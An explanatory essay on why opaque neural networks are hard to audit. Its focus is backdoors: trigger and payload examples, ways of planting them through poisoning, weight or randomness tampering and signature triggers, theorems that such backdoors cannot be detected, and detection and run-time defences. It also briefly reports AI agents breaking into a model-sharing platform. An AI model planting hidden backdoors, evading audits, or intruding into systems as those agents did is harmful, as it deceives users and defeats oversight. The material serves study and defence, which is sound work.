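# Neural network opacity as a safety problem: why black-box models are hard to audit before deployment

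## What makes a neural network opaque and what an audit must show

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Engineers choose the general form of the function, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Neural networks classify images, estimate medical risks and, as large language models, write text and software. Researchers call them opaque, or black boxes, because even someone who has all the weights cannot work out from them why the network gives its outputs. This makes it hard to decide whether to approve a model for use. The problem is worst with backdoors, which are hidden rules that somebody deliberately puts into a model to change its behaviour only when a chosen pattern appears in the input.

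### How a network computes and how training sets its weights

A classifier of handwritten digits makes a convenient example. Its input is a small grey image, 28 pixels by 28, which amounts to 784 numbers. The network consists of layers, and each layer consists of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Suppose two inputs are 0.8 and 0.3, their weights 0.5 and −1.2, and the bias 0.1. The sum is 0.14. A common non-linear function leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so this neuron's output, its activation, is 0.14. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early paper on backdoors, write the work of a whole layer in one line:

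$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the list of activations in layer $i$, and $a_0$ is the input. The table of weights $w_i$ connects layer $i$ to the layer before it, $b_i$ is the list of biases, and $\phi$ is the non-linear function. The last layer converts its activations into ten probabilities, one for each digit. A language model works on the same principle but has a different input and output. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

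A neural network's weights stay the same for every input. Its activations are intermediate values that exist only while it processes a particular input. An auditor can therefore study the weights without running the network, but has to choose an input to see any activations.

This arithmetic is simple and open to inspection. A network is opaque because there is so much of it and because of how the weights arise. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), a paper on detecting backdoors, gives the example of a digit classifier with only three layers and 25 million weights. Training starts from arbitrary weights, measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones, computes which small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes the changes and repeats. The goal is only to minimise the total error on the examples, so no weight or group of weights has to stand for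 a concept that a person would recognise. If the network comes to treat a closed loop above a straight stroke as the sign of a nine, no engineer wrote that rule, and it exists only as many small adjustments that also serve other purposes.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that a full record of the training does not make up for this. They distinguish prediction opacity, which is not knowing which real-world patterns a finished network encodes, from learning opacity, which is not knowing how its weights developed as they did. Even designers with complete access to the training process face learning opacity, which the paper attributes to the outcome's dependence on random starting weights, feedback in the updating procedure, and sensitivity to the training data. Because these are features of how networks learn, Stein and Raidl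 suggest that some of the opacity may be irreducible. They base this suggestion on a philosophical analogy with complex systems in nature, not on a measurement of how much researchers could eventually explain.

### Reviewing weights and reviewing source code

If a programmer wanted an ordinary program to misbehave whenever the phrase "Quartz ledger:" appeared, they would have to write that condition into the source code. A reviewer could search for every text comparison, ask what it is for, and run any suspicious code on its own. A neural network with the same defect has no such line of code. The weights used to recognise the phrase are in the same tables as the weights used for legitimate work, and they look no different. An attacker could add a separate trigger detector to the network, but anyone who read the design would see it. Gu and colleagues showed that training can instead put the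 same behaviour into the weights of a network whose design the customer has fixed.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares an auditor who can only query a model to someone who judges software without reading or modifying its source code. The comparison is fair up to a point, but it can wrongly suggest that an auditor who has the weights could review them like source code. The weights give a computer what it needs to run the model, but they contain nothing written for a human reader.

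Code review can miss faults too. A backdoor can be in a network's architecture, as well as in its training data or weights. The architecture is the diagram of which operations feed which others, and people can read it much as they read code. Yet Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, report a user study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37 percent of professional reviewers noticed a part that the experimenters had inserted. Reviewers at least have a chance of catching a fault in a structure they can read, whereas it is not clear what they should look at in the weights.

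### What publishing the weights would and would not cure

In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of algorithmic opacity, a typology that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) restates and extends to AI governance. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company or a state will not show how its system works. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code even when they have it. The third is the mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning. A neural network combines thousands of quantities at once, in proportions that no ordinary chain of reasons reproduces. Burrell separated the three because each needs a different remedy.

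Publishing a model's weights removes only some of the secrecy, since the training data may stay private. It doesn't help readers who lack the expertise to understand the model, and although they can hire an expert, the expert still faces the mismatch. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) draws the same distinction in different terms. It separates accidental opacity, which disclosure and effort can reduce, from opacity "per se", where the internal logic is open to inspection but remains unintelligible even to specialists. From here on, "opacity" means opacity per se.

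Secrecy is still a serious obstacle in practice. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved. Better rules could remove these limits, but investigators would still have a model that nobody, including OpenAI, can read.

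### The safety argument

The case for treating opacity as a safety problem runs as follows:

1. A network's behaviour depends on rules that nobody can read from its weights.
2. Tests try only a tiny share of the inputs that the model may meet.
3. A harmful rule can have no visible effect on any of the inputs tested.
4. So a model that passes its tests may still contain such a rule, and passing does not clear it.

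Premises 2 and 3 are enough to show that testing cannot clear a model, and both are also true of ordinary software. Premise 1 matters because it rules out reading the program instead. A bank that cannot test every transaction can have somebody read its software, but the buyer of a neural network has no equivalent option. The argument is therefore weakest at premise 1. If researchers could read the relevant rules, or find a reliable sign of harmful ones without reading the rest, they might be able to clear a model even though testing could not. The argument is about what a buyer is entitled to believe, and it gives no reason to think that any particular model is bad.

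Testing is still useful on this view. If 1,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use all produce acceptable answers, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such prompts would produce a bad one. But this estimate applies only to prompts drawn the same way, so it does not cover prompts chosen by someone who knows a backdoor's trigger.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different premises. Premise 2 is arithmetic. Studies of network internals test premise 1 by measuring how much of a network's working people can explain. Mathematical results bear on premises 1 and 3, because a proof can establish that some hidden rules leave no sign in the weights or outputs that any practical auditor would find. Planted-backdoor experiments, in which researchers insert a known backdoor and then look for it, support premise 3 when the altered model passes its normal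 tests, but they weaken the argument from premise 1 when a screening method finds the backdoor anyway. Blind audits also test how much premise 1 matters, under harder conditions, because nobody tells the auditor what, if anything, is there. Observations of released models provide evidence about premise 3 and about how often the possibility it describes occurs.

### The pneumonia model that nobody dared to use

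The argument holds even without an attacker. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients, the network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each fact about the patient one weight and adds up the results. AUC is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. On another set of patients, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

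The project also tried a less accurate system that produced readable rules, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using the rule to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous, because it would have steered asthmatics away from the care that was keeping them alive.

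The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma entry. They still decided against the networks because they worried about similar patterns that no readable system had happened to expose. They thought pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive care, which would lead the network to rate them as low-risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let a person find the weight responsible and change its sign.

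Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the second set, 14,199 patients with 46 recorded features each, with a more flexible kind of readable model. It adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, each of which a doctor can view as a graph. It scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The old network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so the readable model was almost as accurate here, although the comparison leaves out the data on which the network had its large advantage. The graphs showed the asthma effect again, as well as lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. A later account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, says the team believes the 1990s network had also learned such patterns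 for chest pain and heart disease. This is plausible, but nobody could read the network to confirm it.

The asthma case is limited evidence about larger models for two reasons. First, the fault lay as much in the data as in the network. The test patients came from the same hospitals and showed the same pattern, so accuracy tests would have rewarded the asthma rule. Second, the model had 46 inputs, so an auditor could switch the asthma entry on and off for the same patient, see how the predicted risk changed, and then do the same for every other input and all 1,035 pairs. A language model accepts any text, so it has no such list of entries to switch.

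### A toy backdoor and the measures used to judge detectors

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a modest set of examples, teaches a small language model to answer questions about capital cities. Users often suggest an answer when they ask. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and thinks it is Quito, the model replies that it is Lima. The backdoored version does the same unless the question begins with the words "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees that the capital is Quito.

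The phrase is called the trigger, and the behaviour it switches on, here agreement with the user's wrong suggestion, is called the payload. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and it is close to 100 percent for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary questions the model gets right, about 88 percent in Khilar's models. A competent attacker does not change clean accuracy, because a drop would make the owner suspicious.

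The model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, and the trigger "Quartz ledger:" takes up four of them. Trying all 5.8 billion billion or so four-token sequences at a million prompts a second would take about 185,000 years, and the auditor does not know that the trigger is four tokens long. A real search would be more efficient, and near misses may also set off a backdoor, but guessing is still not a practical way to find one. Checking a guess is quick. Once Khilar had recovered the word "ledger" from the weights alone, a few minutes of trying likely completions would have been enough to confirm the backdoor.

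Other measures describe the detector rather than the backdoor. Suppose an auditor receives 100 copies of the capitals model, 50 backdoored and 50 clean. A screening method flags 45 of the backdoored copies and 5 of the clean ones, so its detection rate is 90 percent and its false-positive rate is 10 percent. Most methods produce a score, and the auditor decides how high it must be to count as suspicious. Raising that threshold lowers both rates. AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored copy scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation.

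These figures look better in a balanced test than they would in use. If one model in 1,000 on a public repository had a backdoor, the same method would flag about 100 clean models for every backdoored one it caught. A low false-positive rate therefore matters a great deal when screening models in bulk, and a high AUC does not guarantee one.

### How the argument entered research on backdoors

Gu and colleagues considered customers who pay someone else to train a network, or who download a trained one and adapt it. Such customers normally check the network's accuracy on held-out examples. In the digit experiments, the backdoored networks mislabelled more than 99 percent of the images that carried the trigger. On clean images, their error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and some were lower, so the customer's check would have passed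 all of them. The experiment illustrates premise 3. Gu and colleagues ended their summary by calling for tools to inspect neural networks, similar to those that exist for verifying and debugging software.

Two years later, Wang and colleagues explicitly blamed opacity for making backdoors possible. They argued that nobody can test a network's behaviour exhaustively, and that without transparency there is no guarantee about how it will behave on untested inputs. But their detector does not explain the network. It searches for a symptom of a backdoor, an unusually small pattern that pushes every input towards one label. Much of the later research also tries to get round premise 1 without refuting it.

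### What an audit would have to establish

An auditor can prove that a model has a backdoor by producing one trigger that works, but clearing the model requires supporting a claim about every input, including those nobody has thought of. When an audit finds no backdoor, the model may not have one, or the method may be unable to detect it. Only the method's record on known backdoors helps distinguish these cases.

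In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that audits state how much assurance they give on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The scale covers far more than backdoors, but only an audit at the highest level could rule out that a developer had planted one or was covering for an employee who had.

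What an auditor can find depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues also distinguish grey-box access, to some of the internals, and "outside-the-box" access, to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. The advantage of white-box access is clearest in the search for a trigger. A black-box auditor has to guess phrases and check the replies, whereas an auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output and follow those changes towards suspicious behaviour, which is the basis of trigger inversion.

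Goyal and colleagues measured how much access to a model's internals helps with tasks other than backdoor detection. It helped very little in estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently, because that is a property of the outputs and can be measured with more queries. It helped more in detecting lies told by language models. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell lies from honest replies. With 3,000 example transcripts but no access to the hidden layers, the detector reached an AUC of 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, it reached 0.92 on only 100 transcripts and 0.98 on all 3,000. On kinds of lie that were not in the training data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and all the data, and for one kind of lie more access made the results worse.

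The activations helped the probe learn to recognise the lies in its training examples, although no one understood how the models lie. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor is worse off, because they have no examples of its payload to train a probe on.

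## What mathematics says an auditor can and cannot rule out

### Guessing and sampling

Finding a trigger by trying every phrase is slow, even if the trigger is one token shorter than "Quartz ledger:". A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens yields $50{,}000^3$, or $1.25 \times 10^{14}$, three-token phrases, which would take about 4,000 years to test at 1,000 phrases a second. The number of possible images is far larger, at about $10^{1888}$ for a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades.

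Random sampling costs far less and gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of the prompts that ordinary users send. If the auditor picks $n$ of those prompts at random, the chance that all of them pass is $(1-p)^n$. The auditor then looks for the largest $p$ that would still produce a clean run 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

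The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and it gives the earlier figure of 3 in 1,000.

The rule bounds an average over ordinary traffic, so it does not cover an attacker who types the trigger every time, and a larger sample hardly helps. If users type a certain three-token phrase by accident once in $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ prompts, a backdoor on that phrase adds almost nothing to $p$. Lowering the bound to that level would take $3.75 \times 10^{14}$ random prompts, three times as many as it would take to try every three-token phrase once.

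### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification replaces sampling with a proof that covers every input in some region. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied this problem for networks that use ReLU, the non-linear function that replaces negative sums with zero. They proved that deciding whether any input in a region breaks a given condition is NP-complete. This means no algorithm can be fast on every instance unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

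Verification is difficult because each ReLU neuron can be either on or off. Once someone fixes which neurons are on, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But $k$ neurons have $2^k$ possible on-off patterns. Katz and colleagues studied small drone collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons, so up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. They still proved several useful properties, because most patterns never occur and a good algorithm can discard many of them at once. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify.

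Verifiers can now handle image classifiers with millions of weights. They mostly prove local statements, for example that a classifier will keep the same label for a given photograph if each pixel changes by less than a set amount. Such a proof does not cover a sticker in the corner, which changes a few pixels by a lot, and each photograph needs its own proof.

The auditor also needs a condition to verify. For a classifier, this could be "no patch of this size makes it put every image in the same class". Nobody has a formula that separates harmful text from harmless text, so for a language model the auditor would have no condition to give the verifier, even if the verifier could handle billions of weights.

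### What a proof of undetectability compares

An auditor who cannot check every input might still try to recognise a backdoored model by some other sign. Cryptographers study this problem as a game. A referee tosses a coin to choose between an honestly trained model and a backdoored one, gives the chosen model to the auditor, and asks which it is. The auditor's advantage is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, so a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.

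A backdoor is computationally undetectable if the advantage is close to zero for every auditor whose running time is polynomial in the size of the model, which is the usual formal meaning of "efficient". It is statistically undetectable if the same holds for auditors with unlimited time. Proofs of computational undetectability usually work by reduction. They show that anyone who could detect the backdoor could also solve some problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. Each theorem proves that the backdoors from one attack on one class of networks escape detection, and an auditor may still catch most others.

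### Signatures and tampered random numbers

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the earliest of these proofs in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company can sell this service to applicants.

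Their black-box result holds for every classifier. The hidden rule activates only when an input contains a valid digital signature, a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), which almost all of cryptography also assumes. Under that assumption, no efficient auditor who queries the model can find even one input on which it differs from the clean original, because any such input would contain a forged signature. For black-box audits, this proves the earlier premise that a model can contain a harmful rule with no visible effect on the inputs tested.

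An auditor who has the weights still cannot find a triggered input, because the weights only help to check signatures. But Goldwasser and colleagues do not hide the part of the network that checks signatures, so an auditor who studies the network may notice it and see that a loan model does not need it. The auditor could then know that the model has a backdoor without ever managing to trigger it. Observing the attacker use the backdoor would not help much either, because examples of triggered applications do not enable anyone to make new ones.

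The white-box construction avoids the visible machinery, but it applies to a much narrower class of networks, those with a single hidden layer of fixed random weights, where training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient auditor can tell the tampered network from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

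The assumption depends on the non-linear function. For networks that use cosines, the proof assumes that problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems being hard. For ReLU networks, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network of points.

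The white-box backdoors have weaknesses that the signature version lacks. Anyone who sees one triggered input beside its original can work out the key and use it on any other input. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a trainer can make the signature version survive further training, but they leave open whether the same is possible for the white-box versions. That question matters because most networks in use are trained extensively after their random start.

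The paper also describes a defense against the white-box attack, which requires control of the random numbers used in training. A client such as the bank can block the attack by supplying those numbers and demanding a cryptographic proof that the trainer used them. Producing the proof takes the trainer considerably more work than the training itself, and the proof is of little use to a client who relies on the trainer to choose the method.

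Another defence doesn't require the client to find triggers. The client adds random noise to an input several times, runs the model on each copy and averages the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if the correct answer changes smoothly with the input, this neutralises every trigger much smaller than the noise, no matter who built the model or how. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and adding more noise to counter it makes the model less accurate.

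### Pretrained image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended white-box undetectability from networks with a single hidden layer to the kind of pretrained image classifiers that people download, including two standard designs, convolutional networks and vision transformers. The attack changes only the last few layers, which turn an image's features into a label. The auditor has all the weights, knows the general method and can draw on the same kind of data as the attacker.

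The proof assumes that a problem called Sparse PCA is hard. The task is to tell whether a few hundred random arrows in a thousand-dimensional space spread evenly in all directions or stretch slightly along one hidden direction that involves only a handful of the thousand coordinates. Someone with unlimited time could test every possible handful of coordinates. When the stretch is faint enough, nobody knows a fast method, and a fast method would also solve the planted clique problem. The changed weights in the backdoored classifier correspond to the stretched arrows.

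The coin-toss game needs a population of clean models for comparison, but nobody can write down the probability distribution of an ordinary pretrained classifier, as they can for a random network. Choudhary and colleagues therefore create a population by adding random noise to weights in the last layers of one clean classifier. If the classifier is confident enough in its answers, the noise leaves nearly all of them unchanged, so a fair detector has to pass the noisy copies as clean. Choudhary and colleagues prove that no efficient auditor can tell these copies from backdoored ones with an advantage that persists as the layers get wider.

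They correctly conclude that any detector able to catch this backdoor must also reject harmless models at a similar rate, but those harmless models are the noisy copies. Few people upload a classifier with random noise in its final layers. If such noise is recognisable, a platform could refuse every model that has it, which would catch the attack and inconvenience hardly anyone. An auditor who holds the original classifier could more simply refuse any change the supplier cannot account for. Neither policy contradicts the theorem, because neither requires knowing whether the noise conceals a backdoor.

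The guarantee is also weaker than most cryptographic guarantees, in which the attacker's chance of success shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial as the system grows. Here the auditor's advantage tends to zero at an unspecified rate, so the theorem doesn't bound that advantage for a layer of a particular width.

In the experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the backdoored versions of one convolutional network, ResNet-18, averaged 78.3 percent accuracy, against 86.8 percent for the noisy clean copies. An auditor who knew what accuracy to expect could have identified many of them with an ordinary test. The vision transformers lost only 0.2 points on the same images, and three published detectors did little better than guessing across all the networks. So the attack can be stealthy in practice, but at these sizes the evidence comes from the experiments, not the theorem.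 Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether the method works on text.

### When unlimited computation does not help

All the results so far would fail against an auditor with unlimited computing power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, remove that escape for a class of deep networks. The auditor again has every weight. The networks must meet three conditions:

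- The first layer consists of fixed random weights and reduces $n$ input numbers to a smaller number $m$.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor squash differences between their inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values.

The backdoor in these networks lets the holder of the key take any input and produce a quite different one to which the network gives almost the same output. A system that compares images by their network outputs might then accept one picture as a match for another that looks nothing like it. The key does not let its holder choose the output, so the backdoor does not switch on a payload. Bogdanov and colleagues describe stronger forms of control as an open question.

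They prove that no test of any kind, however slow, can separate the backdoored networks from honest ones with an advantage above roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

up to constant and logarithmic factors. This part of the theorem needs no cryptographic assumption. The assumption, again about lattices, comes in for the claim that the key is worth having: without it, no efficient attacker can find any pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

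All networks of this type, including honest ones, contain such pairs of inputs, so an auditor who could search forever could find them in either an honest network or a backdoored one. The auditor could never establish whether the trainer already knew one, because the weights of the two networks look alike. The difference is in what the trainer has recorded elsewhere. An audit can therefore confirm that bad inputs exist, but it cannot determine from the weights whether anyone has arranged to exploit them.

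Bogdanov and colleagues also correct an earlier result. They point out that in the cosine networks of Goldwasser and colleagues, someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work better than the ones the key provides. That backdoor is undetectable but gives its owner no advantage. In the newer construction, the owner's advantage over everyone else grows exponentially with $n/m$.

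The bound is weak for networks of modest size. The demonstration network reduces the 784 pixels of a small clothing image to 256 numbers, and $\sqrt{256/784}$ is 0.57. Ignoring the unknown constants, a bound of 0.57 would allow an auditor to do much better than guess. Limiting the auditor's advantage to 0.01 would require reducing roughly a million inputs to a hundred numbers.

The researchers also tried four search algorithms on single random layers with a planted key, and none came close to matching it. But they set the key's strength at about a billion in those trials, while with 100 inputs and 10 outputs the theorem supports a strength of only around $2^{10}$, or a thousand, before further reductions. At a billion, the layer is statistically distinguishable from one without a planted key, and Bogdanov and colleagues only conjecture that the difference would be too hard to find in practice.

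The three conditions also exclude most networks in use. An ordinary classifier reduces its features to a few labels, which violates the second condition, so the demonstration produces a numerical description of each picture instead of a label. The conditions exclude language models too. Kalavasis and colleagues published the closest white-box result for them in 2024. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it started as. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the technique is far from practical and that even the honest models in the comparison have to contain scrambled circuits. Finding such a circuit in an ordinary language model would give an auditor good reason to investigate.

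### Detectors that know nothing about the attack

Those attackers all control the weights or the random numbers used to produce them. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) consider a weaker attacker, who can only replace a fraction of the training examples before someone else trains the model in the standard way. They ask whether a detector that knows nothing about the attack could work against every such attacker.

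The negative answer holds even for a detector with more information than a real auditor would have. The detector sees the training data and knows the exact probability distribution of clean data, and the attacker's examples must differ substantially from clean ones as a population. If there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector still does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and attack. An auditor who sees only the trained model has less information and cannot do better.

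Suppose, for example, that clean examples are spread evenly over all possible examples, and the attacker draws from a secret, randomly chosen half of them. As long as no example turns up twice, a sample from the secret half looks exactly like a sample from the whole. Only repeats can reveal the attack, and they are extremely rare in a large space.

Real data is finite, and Pichler and colleagues calculate how large the training set must then be before detection becomes possible. The required size grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible examples. For 28-by-28 grey images, a 5 percent error rate and an attacker who draws from half the space of possible images, it is about $10^{944}$ training images.

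That number covers every conceivable kind of data, including images of pure static, so it is not a forecast. Photographs of road signs have far more structure than static, and a yellow square on a stop sign stands out against it. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors succeed in particular settings, but they conclude that each successful detector must rely on some assumption about the attacker, stated or not, and that an attacker who violates the assumption may escape detection. They also found that almost all published defences had been tested only on backdoored models, with no report of how often they flagged clean ones.

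### Checking inputs while the model runs

Auditors may have better prospects if they wait for a suspicious input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has the full model and must decide whether one particular input is a trigger. Their game is for classifiers with two possible answers:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original classifier from some class.
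2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ from the original on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original classifier with a random input or the backdoored one with its trigger, and has to say which.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could start with a classifier that already had an odd exception at that point and "backdoor" it by moving the exception elsewhere. The clean and backdoored classifiers would then look the same. Because the trigger must be random, the theorem covers only attackers whose method works for almost any trigger, not an attacker who picks one convenient phrase.

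The answer depends on how flexible the class of classifiers is. The standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Take the rules of the form "positive above some threshold" on a line. They can give a single point either label. With two points, they can never make the lower one positive and the higher one negative, so their VC dimension is 1. Large neural networks have enormous VC dimensions. For a defender with unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable probability of a correct answer is

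$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC} \cdot \varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. If the VC dimension is a billion, the defender can be confident only when the backdoor changes the answer on far fewer than one input in a billion.

Rarer backdoors are easier to catch at run time but harder to catch in testing. At run time, the defender labels a small random sample of inputs with the suspect model, uses those labels to predict what the answer to a suspicious input should be, and compares the prediction with the model's answer. A rare backdoor almost never affects the sample, so the prediction reflects the original classifier. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote removes most of the remaining errors.

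For defenders with limited time, Christiano and colleagues prove that any class that is efficiently learnable from examples is also efficiently defendable. They also show that, under cryptographic assumptions that include obfuscation, no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which is broad enough to include whatever a practical network computes. This again rules out a universal method, but it does not imply that any given trained network is hard to defend.

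Decision trees are an encouraging example. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender can check an input in the time it takes to run the tree once, which is much faster than learning the tree from examples. Changing the tree's answer on only a few inputs generally requires a long path of questions to single them out. A random input seldom follows such a long path, so the defender can treat one that does as suspicious. Nobody has an equivalent method for neural networks in general, and finding one would require identifying a feature of their internal workings that plays the same role as path length.

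### Hand-built and trained-in backdoors

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a recent reply to the impossibility results, also uses the link between learning and defence. It distinguishes backdoors by how the hidden rule gets into the model. An attacker can build a backdoor by hand, by setting weights directly or manipulating the random numbers behind them, or train it in with examples that pair triggered inputs with the payload. Kaneko proves that the rule of a trained-in backdoor cannot be kept secret in the way that a digital signature's key can, provided that the rule enters only through the training labels.

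Suppose an attacker trains a model on $m$ examples, some triggered and some not, and the model then responds correctly to triggers it has never seen. The training procedure must have learned the rule for recognizing triggers from those $m$ examples, so an auditor with $m$ labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker could not have trained it into the model either. A secret key does not change this, because either the key is part of the input, where a white-box auditor can read it, or it influenced the model only through the labels.

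Kaneko checked this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and one hidden rule was that the number in one secret position had to be at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models classified 86 to 94 percent of new lists correctly, and the auditor's models 85 to 93 percent. Another rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, in a form that this kind of training cannot learn. Both sides scored about 50 percent on it, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples. Three published attacks triggered by a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words gave similar results, with attacker and auditor within about two percentage points of each other.

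This does not contradict the undetectability theorems, because Goldwasser and colleagues, Choudhary and colleagues, and Bogdanov and colleagues all assume an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers, and Kaneko excludes such attackers by definition. That exclusion also covers a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so that even an auditor with the weights cannot bring out the payload. Khilar, who recovered the word "ledger" from a model's weights, makes the same distinction and treats that success as an example of Kaneko's claim. Khilar also notes that the impossibility results limit the search for triggers as well as detection, since anyone who finds a working trigger has detected the backdoor.

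The reply helps less than it first appears to, even for trained-in backdoors. The auditor needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including a fair sample of triggered inputs, which the auditor lacks before deployment. Someone who already has thousands of triggered inputs knows that the model has a backdoor and wants to find out how far it extends. That is a real problem after an attack, but it is different from clearing a model for use. Kaneko states that the theorem concerns reconstructing the rule and does not cover detecting a backdoor, producing a first trigger or removing the behaviour.

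This also explains why Kaneko's positive result is compatible with the negative result of Pichler and colleagues, although both concern poisoned training data. The detectors in the negative result fail because they have no information about the attacker's examples, whereas Kaneko's auditor starts with the attacker's distribution. When Pichler and colleagues also provide that distribution, the task becomes a standard comparison of two known distributions, and a detector can succeed if the two differ enough.

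In one experiment, Kaneko tried to obtain it from the model. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. A trigger-inversion program called Piccolo proposed likely inputs, and Kaneko labelled each one by running the backdoored model to see whether the payload appeared. With one or two strings, these labels were as good as the true ones. With three to eight, the auditor needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000. However, Kaneko had given Piccolo the payload, a fixed sentence, as its target, which an auditor who does not know what the misbehaviour looks like could not do.

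How useful the reply is in practice therefore depends on the attacker. It covers an outsider who slips mislabelled examples into somebody else's training data, unless the outsider also tailors the inputs to a secret key. Kaneko's definition excludes such tailoring, and no known poisoning attack uses it to gain cryptographic protection. The company that trains the bank's loan model, however, can use any method it likes, and the bank receives only the finished weights, which don't record whether training alone produced them.

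## Studies of how readable the inside of a network is

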